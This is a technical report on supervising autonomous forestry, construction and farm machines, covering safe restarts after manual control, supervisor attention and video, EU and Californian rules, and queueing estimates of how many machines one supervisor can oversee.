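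Suppose AORO's crane is about to grip a log when a fault stops it. An operator takes over, lifts the log with the crane and switches back to automatic mode with the log still in the air. The task manager's record still shows an empty grapple above a log on the ground. If the task manager resumes at the paused stage, it first opens the grapple, and the log falls.

A milder version of this can happen with ADAPT. Its software assumes that a pallet out of view remains where the camera last detected it, which is normally sensible because pallets do not move by themselves. It deletes a pallet from its map only if the camera fails to detect it for a while when it should be visible. If a worker moves a pallet while it is out of view, the old position stays in the map until the forklift returns and the camera fails to detect the pallet there.

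The same applies to places on a truck. ADAPT measures the edge of the truck's loading platform once per loading cycle and calculates from it where each pallet should go. Because the calculation uses only the edge, it works on a partly loaded truck but cannot detect a pallet that the supervisor has just put in the next free place by hand. The forklift would need another check, such as a camera image of the place, before it lowered its load there.

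The following checks cover the main dangers:

| Before the job resumes | What could otherwise happen |
|---|---|
| The cause of the stop has gone | The machine repeats the mistake |
| Nobody is in the work area, including the person who took over | The first movement hits someone |
| The manual controls are in neutral, and only one controller can command the machine | A joystick and the planner send conflicting commands |
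| The machine has measured its own position again | It drives back to a waypoint that the operator has already passed |
| The arm, load and chassis are as the next stage requires | The grapple opens with a log in it |
| The machine has deleted or remeasured the positions of logs, pallets and trucks | The arm reaches for something that has gone |
| The job record includes what the person did | The machine repeats finished work or leaves a gap |
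| Other machines on the job have the new information | A truck drives into a space that is no longer free |

The machine can make some of these checks itself. For example, it can stay in manual mode until every joystick is in neutral. A person has to make others. On AORO, the operator would have to confirm the grapple is empty. The supervisor also has to look for people in places the machine's sensors do not cover.

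ADAPT's restart after manual control avoids many of these problems but adds driving, because the forklift begins by searching for pallets again. The restart also gives the wrong result if the supervisor has already moved one of four ordered pallets by hand and nobody corrects the number.

A better rule for long jobs would be to keep the record of finished work but discard every measurement that the person may have made invalid. The task manager would then test the start condition of each remaining stage with new measurements and begin at the first unfinished one. If it could not confirm a condition, it would query the supervisor. After a stop in which nobody has touched anything, it can resume directly if the supervisor confirms that nothing has moved. A forklift that has waited an hour for clearance should measure its surroundings again in any case.

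### Attention during monitoring

Continuous supervision works only if the person keeps watching, which is hard when nothing happens. In *Real-Time Sensory Information for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Mann, Edet and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated crop sprayer. Participants watched the sprayer's display and clicked a button when an alert announced an error. In some sessions they also played a game on a second screen, which stood in for a supervisor's other work.

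Participants responded significantly faster when they had no game to play, but most of them grew bored in those sessions, yawning, blinking often and shifting in their seats. The experiment doesn't show whether their faster response would last through an eight-hour shift. It supports using alerts, since participants noticed all the types tested, even while playing.

The experiment compared light, sound and vibration, alone and in every combination. Light with vibration produced the fastest average response, but the advantage was statistically significant only with tractor noise in the background. A vibrating wristband might therefore help a supervisor in the cab of another machine more than one in a quiet office. Mann and colleagues caution that both the simulation and the game may have been simpler than real work.

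### The value of live video

Live video can distract supervisors from better information, though they tend to want it. Panfilov (2017), in *Determining the Importance of Real-Time Visual Information for the Remote Supervision*, tested this with 17 people, five of whom had farming experience. They supervised a simulated autonomous sprayer in 24 trials of about two minutes each. Every trial gave them a screen of dials and indicators, and half the trials added a second screen with video from four cameras on a real tractor and sprayer. Each trial had five or six problems, such as a blocked nozzle or the wrong speed, which the participants had to mark on a form.

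| What the participants had | Problems marked correctly |
|---|---|
| Indicators alone | 93.3% |
| Indicators and video | 84.2% |
| Indicators and video, for problems visible only on the video | 14.7% |

The difference of 9.1 percentage points between the first two rows is statistically significant. The 84.2% appears to leave out the problems that only the cameras showed, so the video reduced performance even on problems that the indicators displayed, probably because people had to divide their attention between two screens. The largest losses were on the small dials.

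The third row gives the results for a simulated sensor failure, when the video was the only source of information. Participants knew that problems could occur, but they noticed only 35.3% of the blocked nozzles, 27% of the wrong speeds, 2.7% of the wrong boom heights and none of the cases in which the sprayer left its path.

The supervisor of a machine like AORO would have to notice on a screen that the crane is returning without a log. An empty grapple is easier to see than a boom at the wrong height, so the supervisor would probably do better than 14.7%, but video would still be a poor substitute for a weight check.

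The test has limits. Problems appeared every 20 to 25 seconds, more often than on a real sprayer, so Panfilov measured how people search two busy screens, not how well they stay alert through hours of normal work. The participants were also fairly young, with an average age of 27.5, and only two had operated a sprayer.

Participants still wanted video, either all the time or on demand, although by the end they spent about 70% of their time on the indicators. According to Mann and colleagues, video gave them a sense of security. After an alert, video also helps the supervisor find out what has happened. In one system of orchard tractors, a tractor that detects an obstacle stops and sends a warning. The supervisor then looks at the video and either lets the tractor continue or sends someone to remove the obstacle.

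The choice of camera view also affects what the supervisor notices. Twenty-nine experienced operators who watched ten video clips of a working sprayer preferred views of the boom and nozzles, the ground ahead, and the whole machine from the air. They tended to describe whatever filled most of the picture. For a forwarder, the equivalent views would probably be the grapple, the trail ahead, and the whole work area. In another test, frisbees lying on the soil were easiest to notice and identify when the forward camera was tilted 30 degrees below the horizontal.

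### The urge to intervene

Supervisors can also step in when they should leave a machine alone. Bogg and Birrell studied this with simulated road vehicles in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026). Each of 24 participants monitored three to nine vehicles in four 15-minute trials. Each vehicle had its own video, a timer showing how long it had been stationary, and a text message giving the reason, such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights". When a vehicle seemed stuck, the participant could call another operator to help it.

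If a vehicle stood still for 10 seconds, the border of its video normally turned amber. In the last event for one vehicle in each trial, the border did not change. Without this alert, participants called for help more often, both when the vehicle might have needed it and when it did not. Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers had expected participants to miss more vehicles in need of help.

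Bogg and Birrell suggest that a stationary vehicle creates tension, and that people feel more responsible when they act than when they wait. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to call for help (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary calls concerned vehicles that had stopped to let passengers in or out. These stops took about 45 seconds on average, and participants could not see whether the passengers had finished. The amber border makes it easier to wait by showing that the system has registered the delay.

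The alert also reduced calls for help in situations designed to prompt them, so it may have reassured some people who should have acted. The text messages seem to have had more influence. Participants called for help 92% of the time when the vehicle requested it, and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it did not.

The result does not show what would happen if a designer added an amber border to a display that never had one. The participants had learned to expect the change of colour, so its absence may have looked like a fault. The event without an alert was also always the last one for that vehicle, so participants may have become quicker to call by then.

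The lesson probably carries over to heavy machines, which also stand still for good reasons. A haul truck waits for its excavator, and AORO pauses before it drives up to a log. A display that shows why the machine is waiting and how long the wait is expected to last should prevent some needless calls. The numbers don't carry over, because a needless call on the road delays passengers, while a needless takeover of a crane creates the dangers of handing control back. Reassurance is also riskier when the machine's diagnosis may be wrong. If a forwarder reports "Loading complete" with an empty grapple, its supervisor would see no reason to step in.

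### Regaining awareness

A person who has been doing something else needs time to understand the situation before taking over. Most of the evidence on this also comes from road vehicles. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and estimated the cars' relative speeds. Placement stopped improving once the clips reached about 7 to 12 seconds, but speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

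A haul truck at 40 km/h covers 133 metres in 12 seconds and 222 metres in 20. Its stopping distance on level ground was 52 metres in the earlier example. The truck should therefore stop before it calls a distant supervisor, because driving on while the supervisor works out what is happening would be unsafe.

Stopping the machine first removes most of the time pressure that makes takeovers difficult in cars, but it does not make the situation easier to understand. The supervisor of a forwarder has to establish where the crane is, whether it holds a log, which stage failed and who is nearby, and may have been supervising a different machine until a moment ago. No one seems to have published measurements of how long this takes with a forestry crane or an excavator. Designers should measure the time from the alert to the first correct decision in their own trials, because a supervisor can press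 a button long before understanding the problem.

The display can shorten this time by showing the current stage, the reason for the stop and a replay of the last few seconds. The replay helps because a live picture of a stationary crane does not show how the crane got there.

### On-site, control-room and distant supervision

Where the supervisor works affects what they can see and how quickly help can arrive. Mann and colleagues distinguish four places from which to supervise a farm machine: the cab of another machine in the same field, the edge of the field, the farm office, and somewhere off the farm.

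A supervisor in the cab of another machine can reach the autonomous one fastest, but has to stop working, and then both machines stand still. A supervisor at the edge of the field can bring supplies, make repairs and answer alerts. One in the office has time for other work but will find it harder to respond quickly. One off the farm would have to send another person, perhaps from a service company, to deal with a breakdown. A comparison of these four locations for large grain farms favoured the edge of the field.

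The same considerations apply to other machines, though the distances can be greater. A person 200 metres away can walk to a stopped forwarder in a little over two minutes. Someone 30 kilometres away needs 36 minutes, driving at 50 km/h. The travel time doesn't matter if the supervisor can clear the stop by video, but it does if a camera connector has come loose and someone has to reattach it.

A person on the site can look behind obstacles and smell leaking oil, but may have to enter the danger area to do so. Fog or a pile of soil can also block the view from the ground. A control room provides quiet, several camera views and colleagues who can take over. It suits mines, where many machines work in one place with a good network and maintenance staff nearby. An operator in a distant centre can serve scattered sites, but delays and gaps in the radio link make manual crane work harder, and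 nobody at the centre can free a jammed saw.

The four duties can be carried out from different places. A forest manager can approve the plan from an office. Someone in a control room can clear most stops by video, as long as the cameras cover the whole path. A takeover needs either an operator on the site or a remote link good enough for crane work. Whoever has the best view of the area where a tree could fall should authorise felling it, and that may be someone on the ground at a safe distance.

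When people in different places share the duties, the system has to make clear who is in charge. If a control-room operator and a site worker can both restart a forwarder, one could set it moving while the other stands beside the crane. A simple remedy is a personal lock. Anyone who enters the work area activates it, and the machine cannot restart until that person releases it.

### The law in December 2026

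New machines in the European Union must comply with the 2006 Machinery Directive until 20 January 2027, when the rules for autonomous machines will change (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The directive assumes that a driver or operator is responsible for a machine's movement, which fits autonomous machines badly.

From that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the directive. Section 3.2.4 of its Annex III requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a *supervisory function* where relevant. HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communication equipment, draws manufacturers' attention to this requirement in a guide to the regulation. Its main points are:

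- The supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely.
- This information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention.
- The supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- These commands may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's travel and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational.
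- The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

The regulation describes supervision as remote and non-permanent, so a supervisor can be on call instead of watching all the time. Full manual control from a distance goes beyond the permitted commands, so a designer would have to treat it as a separate mode and meet the requirements for remote controls. It is less clear whether SAHA's cutting button would count as a "start" command. A manufacturer should settle this with its safety assessor before building such a button into the supervisory function.

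The regulation excludes farm and forestry tractors covered by the EU's separate tractor law, but it applies to machinery mounted on them. It also treats a change to an existing machine, including a software change, as a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard that requires new protective devices and changes to the safety controls. A kit that makes an ordinary excavator autonomous could easily meet this definition, and whoever installs the kit may then have to take on the manufacturer's obligations.

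An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has changed how the Machinery Regulation deals with artificial intelligence. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Without it, a camera system that detects people might have had to meet the technical requirements of both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. The amendment moves the AI Act's technical requirements, including human oversight, into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them, so manufacturers designing machines now do not yet have the final text. In the meantime, EUROGIP notes, they may rely on standards written for the AI Act where these cover the same requirements. The amendment also applies in Northern Ireland, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly.

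California, by contrast, requires an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment while it is moving under its own power, under Section 3441 of its workplace safety rules. An exception allows the operator to be off a furrow-guided machine travelling at no more than 2 miles per hour, but only within 10 feet of the controls and with a good view of the route and nearby workers. In 2022 the state's standards board rejected a petition from the manufacturer Monarch Tractor to allow driverless operation. Anyone planning to use a driverless machine there should check whether the rule has changed since.

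California's rule requires an operator at the controls, while the EU's specifies what the supervisor must be able to see and do. The Californian rule is easier to enforce, because an inspector can see whether someone is at the controls. But it rules out most of the labour saving, and an operator on a self-driving machine can lose attention just as a remote supervisor can.

The EU's approach leaves more to the designer. Its rules for the supervisory function do not set a maximum response time for the supervisor, a number of machines per person, or a list of checks before a machine resumes after manual control. They also do not specify which actions need a person's authorisation. Individual countries may add rules to protect people who use machines, as long as these do not require changes to a machine that conflict with the regulation. For example, a country could require someone to be on site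 during felling.

A machine can also meet the requirement for an indirect view without helping its supervisor much. Four cameras might cover the whole working area, yet the participants in Panfilov's test missed about 85% of the problems that only the cameras showed. The manufacturer therefore has to test both whether the cameras show dangerous situations and whether supervisors notice them in time.

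## Measuring interventions and setting the number of machines per supervisor

Supervision saves labour only if one person can look after several machines. The number depends on how often each machine needs help, how long the help takes, and how often two machines need it at once. A trial with a single machine can measure how often interventions occur and how long they last, but the effect of simultaneous alerts has to be calculated or tested with several machines.

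### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Number of interventions divided by hours of operation |
| Time between interventions | Autonomous working time divided by number of interventions |
| Time per intervention | Time the supervisor spends on all interventions divided by their number |
| Skill required | The least training that would have been enough for each intervention |

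The time per intervention should run from the alert until the supervisor can safely turn to something else. Minutes of manual control are easier to log, but they leave out the time the supervisor takes to notice the alert and work out what has happened.

It can also be hard to tell when a machine began to need help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) distinguishes a sudden event, such as an engine failure, from a slow decline, such as a navigation system losing accuracy. If a burst hose stops a forwarder, the machine's records show the minute it happened. But a forwarder that misses more and more logs keeps working, so someone has to choose a threshold at which it needs a person, such as one missed log in ten. Without that threshold, a trial can record a long period without interventions because nobody stepped in, even if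 the machine needed help.

An hourly rate also makes slow machines look better. If the same share of logs requires intervention, a forwarder that takes twice as long over each log will have half as many interventions per hour. Trial results should therefore also include interventions per log, pallet or load.

### How counting rules change the result

*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 missions in which a walking robot of about 50 kg mapped trees in Finland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A safety operator followed with a remote control and took over when the robot was heading for a collision or a dead end. In principle, every command from the operator was an intervention, but the team merged all commands within 10 seconds into one because some operators reacted sooner than others and steering round a single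 bush could take several commands. Under this rule the missions had 67 interventions in 2.8 hours, or about 24 per hour.

The same 67 interventions give at least three different averages:

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| Mean length of an unbroken autonomous stretch | 111 s |
| Total autonomous time divided by total interventions | 137 s |
| Mean of the 16 missions' own averages | 172 s |

The top figure is the lowest because a mission with two interventions has three autonomous stretches, so the same time is divided by three instead of two. Mattamala and colleagues calculate each mission's average this way. The bottom figure is the highest because three short missions without interventions count as much as a 21-minute mission with ten. The middle figure is the most useful for staffing because it relates the machine's work to the number of times it needed a person.

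Not every stop is an intervention. Bluelight, a company that retrofits rollers for autonomous work, says its rollers have logged more than 300,000 object detections and 60,000 automatic safety stops, according to Equipment World's *Bluelight Expands Retrofit Autonomy to Volvo Articulated Trucks, Cat Rollers*. A stop is an intervention only if the roller needs a person before it can move again, and not if it waits for a pedestrian to pass and then continues by itself.

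Precautionary takeovers are harder to classify, because a safety operator who steers a robot away from a tree cannot know whether it would have turned by itself. Excluding these takeovers makes the machine look more reliable than it is, but including them all makes the count depend partly on how nervous the operator was. Publishing the count both with and without them would let readers choose which to use.

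### ADAPT's record

The trial of the construction forklift ADAPT by Huemer and colleagues is unusually useful because it gives the number, type and skill level of the interventions as well as the time in manual control:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | 303 minutes |
| Pallets loaded | 84 |
| Interventions | 25 |
| Published intervention rate | 4.8 per hour |
| Autonomous time between interventions | 12.1 minutes |
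| Pallets per intervention | 3.4 |
| Manual control | 13 minutes, 10 of them for one satellite-positioning failure |
| Manual control per intervention | 31 seconds |

The intervention rate depends slightly on whether operating time includes manual control. Twenty-five interventions in 303 minutes is 4.95 per hour, but adding the 13 minutes of manual control lowers the rate to 4.75.

The trial also recorded only 25 interventions. If interventions occur independently, that count is consistent with a long-run rate between 3.2 and 7.3 per hour (95% interval). This range applies to the conditions of the trial, which took place on one test site with the truck and loading zones always in the same positions. All the pallets were the standard European type, and their placement within a zone varied by about 30 cm and 15 degrees. A building site with other pallets and more people around could easily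 produce a higher rate.

About two thirds of the interventions were clearances after collision warnings. A few of these warnings were correct, because someone, sometimes the safety operator, was standing in the way. The other interventions came after a machine failed to pick up or set down a pallet, failed to find a path, or lost its position.

Most of the interventions were clearances because ADAPT is designed to wait for a person after every obstacle stop. If it could restart by itself once the path was clear, about 17 of the 25 interventions would be unnecessary and the rate would fall to about 1.6 per hour, although the forklift would stop just as often. Whether it should restart by itself depends on how reliably it detects people.

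The rate was lowest in the rain:

| Weather | Share of the data | Interventions per hour | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 24% | 5.9 | 7 |
| Cloudy | 44% | 5.8 | 14 |
| Rainy, up to 2 mm per hour | 32% | 2.5 | 4 |

On sunny days, dust set off the obstacle detector and direct sunlight made pallets harder to detect. In rain, the stereo camera worked well as long as no drops fell on its lens. But cloudy weather was almost as troublesome as sunshine, which sunlight can't explain, and the whole difference between weather conditions may be due to chance. If weather had no effect, four or fewer of the 25 interventions would occur in the rainy periods about 6% of the time.

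The split by skill matters more for staffing:

| Skill | Approximate number | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Site worker | 18 | Checking that the path is clear and pressing a button |
| Forklift operator | 6 | Driving the forklift or moving a pallet by hand |
| Robotics engineer | 1 | Dealing with the satellite-positioning failure |

The 24 interventions by workers and operators took 3 minutes of manual control in total, an average of 7.5 seconds each. The one intervention by an engineer took more than three times as long as the other 24 combined. A single event is too little data to estimate reliably how often a site needs an engineer. It is consistent with a long-run average of anything from one call every 54 minutes, or several a day, to one every 200 hours, or about one a month.

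### The simple limit

Suppose each machine works by itself for *A* minutes and then needs the supervisor for *S* minutes. One full cycle takes *A* + *S* minutes. With *N* machines, the supervisor has to help each of them once per cycle, which takes *N* × *S* minutes. The work fits only if

*N* × *S* ≤ *A* + *S*

Dividing by *S* gives the largest possible number of machines:

*N* ≤ *A* / *S* + 1

The 1 stands for the machine that the supervisor is helping while the others work. Cummings and Mitchell give the same formula under the name *fan-out*, which researchers first proposed for ground robots. They call *A* the neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops too far. Researchers still use fan-out to estimate how many drones one person can control, according to *FleetScape* (2026).

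For ADAPT, *A* is 12.1 minutes and *S*, counting only manual control, is 0.52 minutes:

*N* ≤ 12.1 / 0.52 + 1 ≈ 24

Without the satellite failure, *S* falls to 0.125 minutes and the limit rises to about 102. Because a single ten-minute event changes the limit by a factor of four, there is good reason to distrust both estimates.

A related calculation gives the share of time a group of machines would keep one person busy. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) does this for robots learning to handle objects such as a computer mouse and a test tube, multiplying the number of robots by the intervention time and dividing by the running time. Ten robots would keep one operator busy for 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. For ten ADAPT forklifts, the share would be 43%. *Reverse to Advance* extrapolates from a single robot and warns that such averages do not set an upper limit on simultaneous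 alerts or waiting times.

One supervisor could handle twenty-four forklifts only if each one requested help exactly when the supervisor finished with another. The supervisor would also have to respond instantly, understand every scene immediately, and never take a break.

### Time to respond and understand

A more realistic *S* includes everything that occupies the supervisor. The trial didn't measure these times, so the following values are assumptions:

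- The supervisor takes 15 seconds to notice the alert and open the right display.
- Understanding the scene takes 60 seconds, including a look at the replay and a check for people around the machine.
- After the restart, the supervisor watches the first movement for 15 seconds.

The 60 seconds is the least certain value. People who watched clips of motorway traffic were still improving their estimates of other cars' speeds after 20 seconds, and a supervisor may have to search several camera views when a forklift stops.

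| Included in *S* | *S* | Largest number of machines |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control only | 31 s | 24 |
| With 15 s to respond | 46 s | 16 |
| With 60 s to understand the scene | 106 s | 7 |
| With 15 s to watch the restart | 121 s | 7 |

Most of the fall comes from the minute the supervisor spends understanding the scene before touching the controls. For a machine like ADAPT, a display that makes the reason for a stop obvious would therefore save the supervisor more time than a faster way to drive the forklift by hand.

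Cummings and Mitchell found a similar effect with a simulation in which one person supervised four military drones. The drones followed their planned routes by themselves, while the person changed plans after unexpected events and gave the commands to arm and fire. The researchers added two kinds of waiting to the fan-out formula, the time a drone spends in a queue and the time before the person realises that it needs help:

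*N* = *A* / (*S* + waiting time) + 1

The predicted number of drones per supervisor fell by up to 67%, mostly because of problems the supervisor had not noticed. It fell by 36% even when the drones were highly automated and the supervisor managed only exceptions. The same reductions would lower the simple limit of 24 forklifts to 8 or 15. The comparison is rough because a forklift that stops and lights a lamp is easier to notice than a drone that is running late.

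Automation meant to help with workload can make things worse. An earlier report from the same laboratory, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (2005), also found that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting. The worst results came from a display that showed the computer's predictions graphically. Users became overwhelmed because they tried to improve all the drones' schedules at once instead of dealing with what was about to happen.

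### Queues

Machines fail at irregular intervals. Sometimes none needs help for half an hour, and then three alerts arrive within a minute. A standard queueing theory model shows how this affects a group of forklifts.

Suppose *k* of the *N* machines are standing still, either receiving help or waiting for it. The other *N* − *k* are working, and each stops on average once every *A* minutes. The supervisor clears one stop every *S* minutes on average. Over a long period, the group must go from *k* stopped machines to *k* + 1 as often as it goes back. If *p*ₖ is the share of time with *k* machines stopped, then

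*p*ₖ₊₁ = *p*ₖ × (*N* − *k*) × *S* / *A*

With the values above, *S*/*A* is 2.02/12.12, or one sixth. For five forklifts, the shares of time with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 machines stopped are in the ratio 1 : 0.833 : 0.556 : 0.278 : 0.093 : 0.015. These numbers add up to 2.775, so the share of time with no machine stopped is 1/2.775, or 36%. The supervisor is busy for the other 64%.

| Machines | Supervisor busy | Average wait before help begins | Share of time each machine works |
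|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | None | 86% |
| 3 | 41% | 0.6 min | 82% |
| 5 | 64% | 1.7 min | 77% |
| 6 | 74% | 2.3 min | 74% |
| 7 | 81% | 3.2 min | 70% |
| 10 | 96% | 7.0 min | 57% |
| 24 | 100% | 34 min | 25% |

The model assumes that machines stop independently and at random, that the supervisor helps them in the order of their alerts and has no other work, and that a waiting machine is safe. It also assumes that the standard deviation of intervention lengths equals their mean. ADAPT's record fits this assumption if the 24 minor interventions took equally long. With the extra 90 seconds added to each intervention, the minor ones would last about 1.6 minutes and the one for the satellite failure would last 11.5 minutes, which gives a mean of 2.0 minutes and a standard deviation of 1.9.

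According to several studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite, people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. A supervisor could oversee at most five forklifts and stay below that level. Even with five, more than half of all alerts would arrive while the supervisor was busy with another machine.

The estimate of five forklifts per supervisor has a wide margin of error. The same rule would allow seven if understanding the scene took 30 seconds, and only four if it took two minutes. ADAPT's intervention rate is also uncertain. The rule allows four forklifts at 7.3 interventions per hour and eight at 3.2.

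An owner might accept a busier supervisor if the machines were cheap and could safely wait, but the gain from each added machine soon shrinks. Ten forklifts, each working 57% of the time, do as much work as 5.7 forklifts that never stop. Adding more couldn't raise the total above the equivalent of six, because the supervisor can't clear stops any faster.

Counting machines also overstates the labour saving. A skilled operator needed 12.1 minutes for a loading task that took ADAPT 14.0 minutes of autonomous work. Five forklifts that work 77% of the time would therefore do about as much work as three skilled operators.

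### Faults that stop every machine

The queueing model fails when one cause stops several machines at once. A gust of dust could set off every obstacle detector on a site. A radio failure could stop every machine that depends on the link and cut off the video the supervisor needs to clear the stops.

Suppose satellite positioning fails for five forklifts at the same time, and each needs ten minutes of attention, as ADAPT did. The first is back at work after 10 minutes and the fifth after 50, so the forklifts lose 150 minutes of working time in total (10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50). If the failures happened on different days, the total would be only 50 minutes. The supervisor works for 50 minutes in both cases, so a calculation based on average workload gives the same result for both. With 24 forklifts failing at once, the last would wait almost four hours for help, and the fleet would lose 50 hours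 of work.

Sharing alerts among several supervisors shortens waits when faults are independent. If two supervisors look after ten forklifts together, instead of five each, the average wait in the model falls from 99 seconds to 51, because one supervisor is often free when the other is busy. Sharing does not help with the satellite failure, because there are twice as many supervisors but also twice as many stopped forklifts. The last ones still wait 40 minutes for help to begin.

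In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied such sudden bursts at centres that assist driverless cars. In one form of assistance, a car approaching a situation it may not be able to handle sends its data to the centre. A computer simulates many versions of what might happen next, and a different person decides what the car should do in each, so that the car has an answer ready when it arrives. One request therefore creates a large batch of tasks. Daw and colleagues based the number of staff on the probability that demand would exceed it, not on the average workload, and in their analysis staff numbers grow in proportion to batch size. They still found remote centres substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car. In a forklift fleet, the batch would come from many machines contributing one task each, but the need for staff would grow in the same way.

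Designers can include such faults by deciding how long the last machine may wait before help begins. If that time is *W* and each machine needs *S* minutes after a shared fault, then

*N* ≤ *W* / *S* + 1

If a stopped forklift may wait at most 20 minutes for help to begin and each recovery takes ten minutes, one supervisor should oversee no more than three forklifts. If all three stopped at once, the third would be back at work after 30 minutes. A harvester with a half-cut tree in its grip can hardly wait at all, so the allowed wait, *W*, is close to zero and the number of machines per supervisor, *N*, is 1. Its supervisor should have no other machine to look after during the cut, though the same person might supervise several harvesters that take turns to cut.

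Fixing the whole fleet with a single repair would be better than adding staff. If the supervisor could restore a shared correction signal and all five forklifts then resumed after a quick check, each would lose little more than ten minutes.

### Experiments with several vehicles

The best-known recent experiment also pointed to five as the best number. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 participants watched three to nine simulated cars in suburban streets modelled on Coventry. They called a separate operator when a car seemed to need help, as in Bogg and Birrell's later test of the amber border. They were most aware of the situation with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. With three, they tended to interfere too much, often calling for help when no car needed it.

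Accounts of the results for nine cars differ. The study's abstract describes nine as manageable for short surges without a significant loss of performance, while Highways News' *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* reports that performance dropped considerably. Neither account supports nine as the normal number for a whole shift. Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond, according to Highways News. Coventry University has promoted five as efficient without overwhelming the operator.

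The match with the five forklifts is largely a coincidence. The Coventry participants watched continuously and never solved a problem themselves, whereas the forklift calculation assumes that machines raise their own alerts and the supervisor only solves problems. A supervisor who had to both watch continuously and solve problems would probably manage fewer than five machines.

In another experiment, fifteen employees of the truck maker Scania, most of them in research and development, each supervised ten simulated trucks driving between two freight hubs. After about 15 minutes of training, they kept the traffic flowing evenly and dealt with staged events. When a bathtub blocked part of the road, for example, they had to allow the truck to cross the lane markings. When a puddle confused the sensors, they drove the truck through it remotely.

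Several participants said they had no problem monitoring ten trucks as long as nothing else was happening. They were less confident about handling several trucks in trouble at once, and several of them missed alarms. They asked for alarms to be ranked by their effect on the whole operation, since a truck stuck at the entrance to a hub soon delays many others. Roadworks were harder to diagnose because they slowed the trucks without raising an alarm. Every participant monitored ten trucks, so the experiment can't show whether five would have been better or 15 possible. It tested whether people could use the control room at all, in sessions of about an hour and a half.

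Results from rough ground are less encouraging. *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators* (Scholtz, 2004) used data from a readiness assessment of off-road robots, including how long people needed to understand each situation before they could help. It concluded that one operator could control two robots in both arid and wooded terrain. Those robots are more than twenty years old, so today's machines should need help less often. But the paper used measured times for understanding the scene, which the ADAPT calculation has to assume, and woodland is more like a forwarder's workplace than the streets of Coventry are.

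These numbers differ partly because the tasks differ. Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one person controlled one to 12 aircraft or one to eight ground vehicles. People who steer by hand can manage fewer vehicles than those who only set goals.

### Working sites

*Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites* (Raczon, 2026) reported in September that a single operator oversees three autonomous rollers on a new runway in Puerto Rico. This trade-press report describes normal work, so it shows the ratio a contractor chose, not the most machines the operator could handle. A runway is also easier to work on than a forest, and rollers don't have to grip or load anything.

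Teams of people run larger fleets. The Japanese contractor Kajima has built dams with an automated fleet, and mine operators supervise driverless trucks from control rooms. Staffing ratios from these commercial operations are company statements unless an outsider has checked who does the work. The ratios also come from sites that the owner can arrange around the machines, for instance by keeping other traffic off their roads.

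The number of machines per control-room supervisor can be misleading because it leaves out the staff who go out to stopped machines. Suppose a mine has 40 trucks, two controllers and four field staff who inspect trucks, clear rocks and reattach loose connectors. That is 20 trucks per controller but fewer than seven per person. If the controllers can hand every long intervention to the field staff, 20 trucks each may be a reasonable workload. If a contractor copied that ratio without the field staff, a controller would have to stop supervising the other 19 machines whenever one needed a visit.

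## Judging when supervision can be reduced

If an owner wants one person to look after several machines, supervision has to change from continuous to on call. The owner then loses a person who may notice a danger that the machine has missed, so the evidence for the change has to be about missed dangers.

About two thirds of the interventions in ADAPT's trial followed the forklift's own collision warnings, which a supervisor on call would also have received. AORO left three logs on the ground without detecting that it had missed them, so it would not have alerted a supervisor on call. An intervention rate doesn't separate these cases, so a trial meant to justify less supervision should also record whether the machine or the person noticed each problem first.

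### The rule of three

A machine may finish a long trial without a single dangerous failure. Its failure rate is still not zero, but the trial limits how high the rate can plausibly be. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is

*P*(none) = exp(−*λT*)

At a rate of 3/*T*, the probability of no dangerous failure in *T* hours is exp(−3), or about 0.05. At any higher rate, more than 95% of *T*-hour trials would include at least one. After *T* hours with no dangerous failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*T*, a result known as the *rule of three*.

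For a rate below one in a million per hour, this means 3/0.000001, or three million, hours, which is what a network for recognising people would need. Few companies have close to that many. Built Robotics, which makes autonomous construction machines, reports more than 25,000 operating hours in total. The table assumes that each machine works 5,000 hours a year.

| Hours without a dangerous failure | Rate they support | What it takes to collect them |
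|---|---|---|
| 5 | Below 0.6 per hour | A trial as long as ADAPT's |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 hours | One machine for seven months |
| 25,000 | Below 1 in 8,300 hours | Built Robotics' total, if it includes no dangerous failure |
| 3 million | Below 1 in a million hours | 100 haul trucks for six years |

One failure raises the limit from 3/*T* to about 4.7/*T*, and two raise it to 6.3/*T*. A fleet with a single dangerous failure would therefore need 4.7 million hours to support the same one-in-a-million claim.

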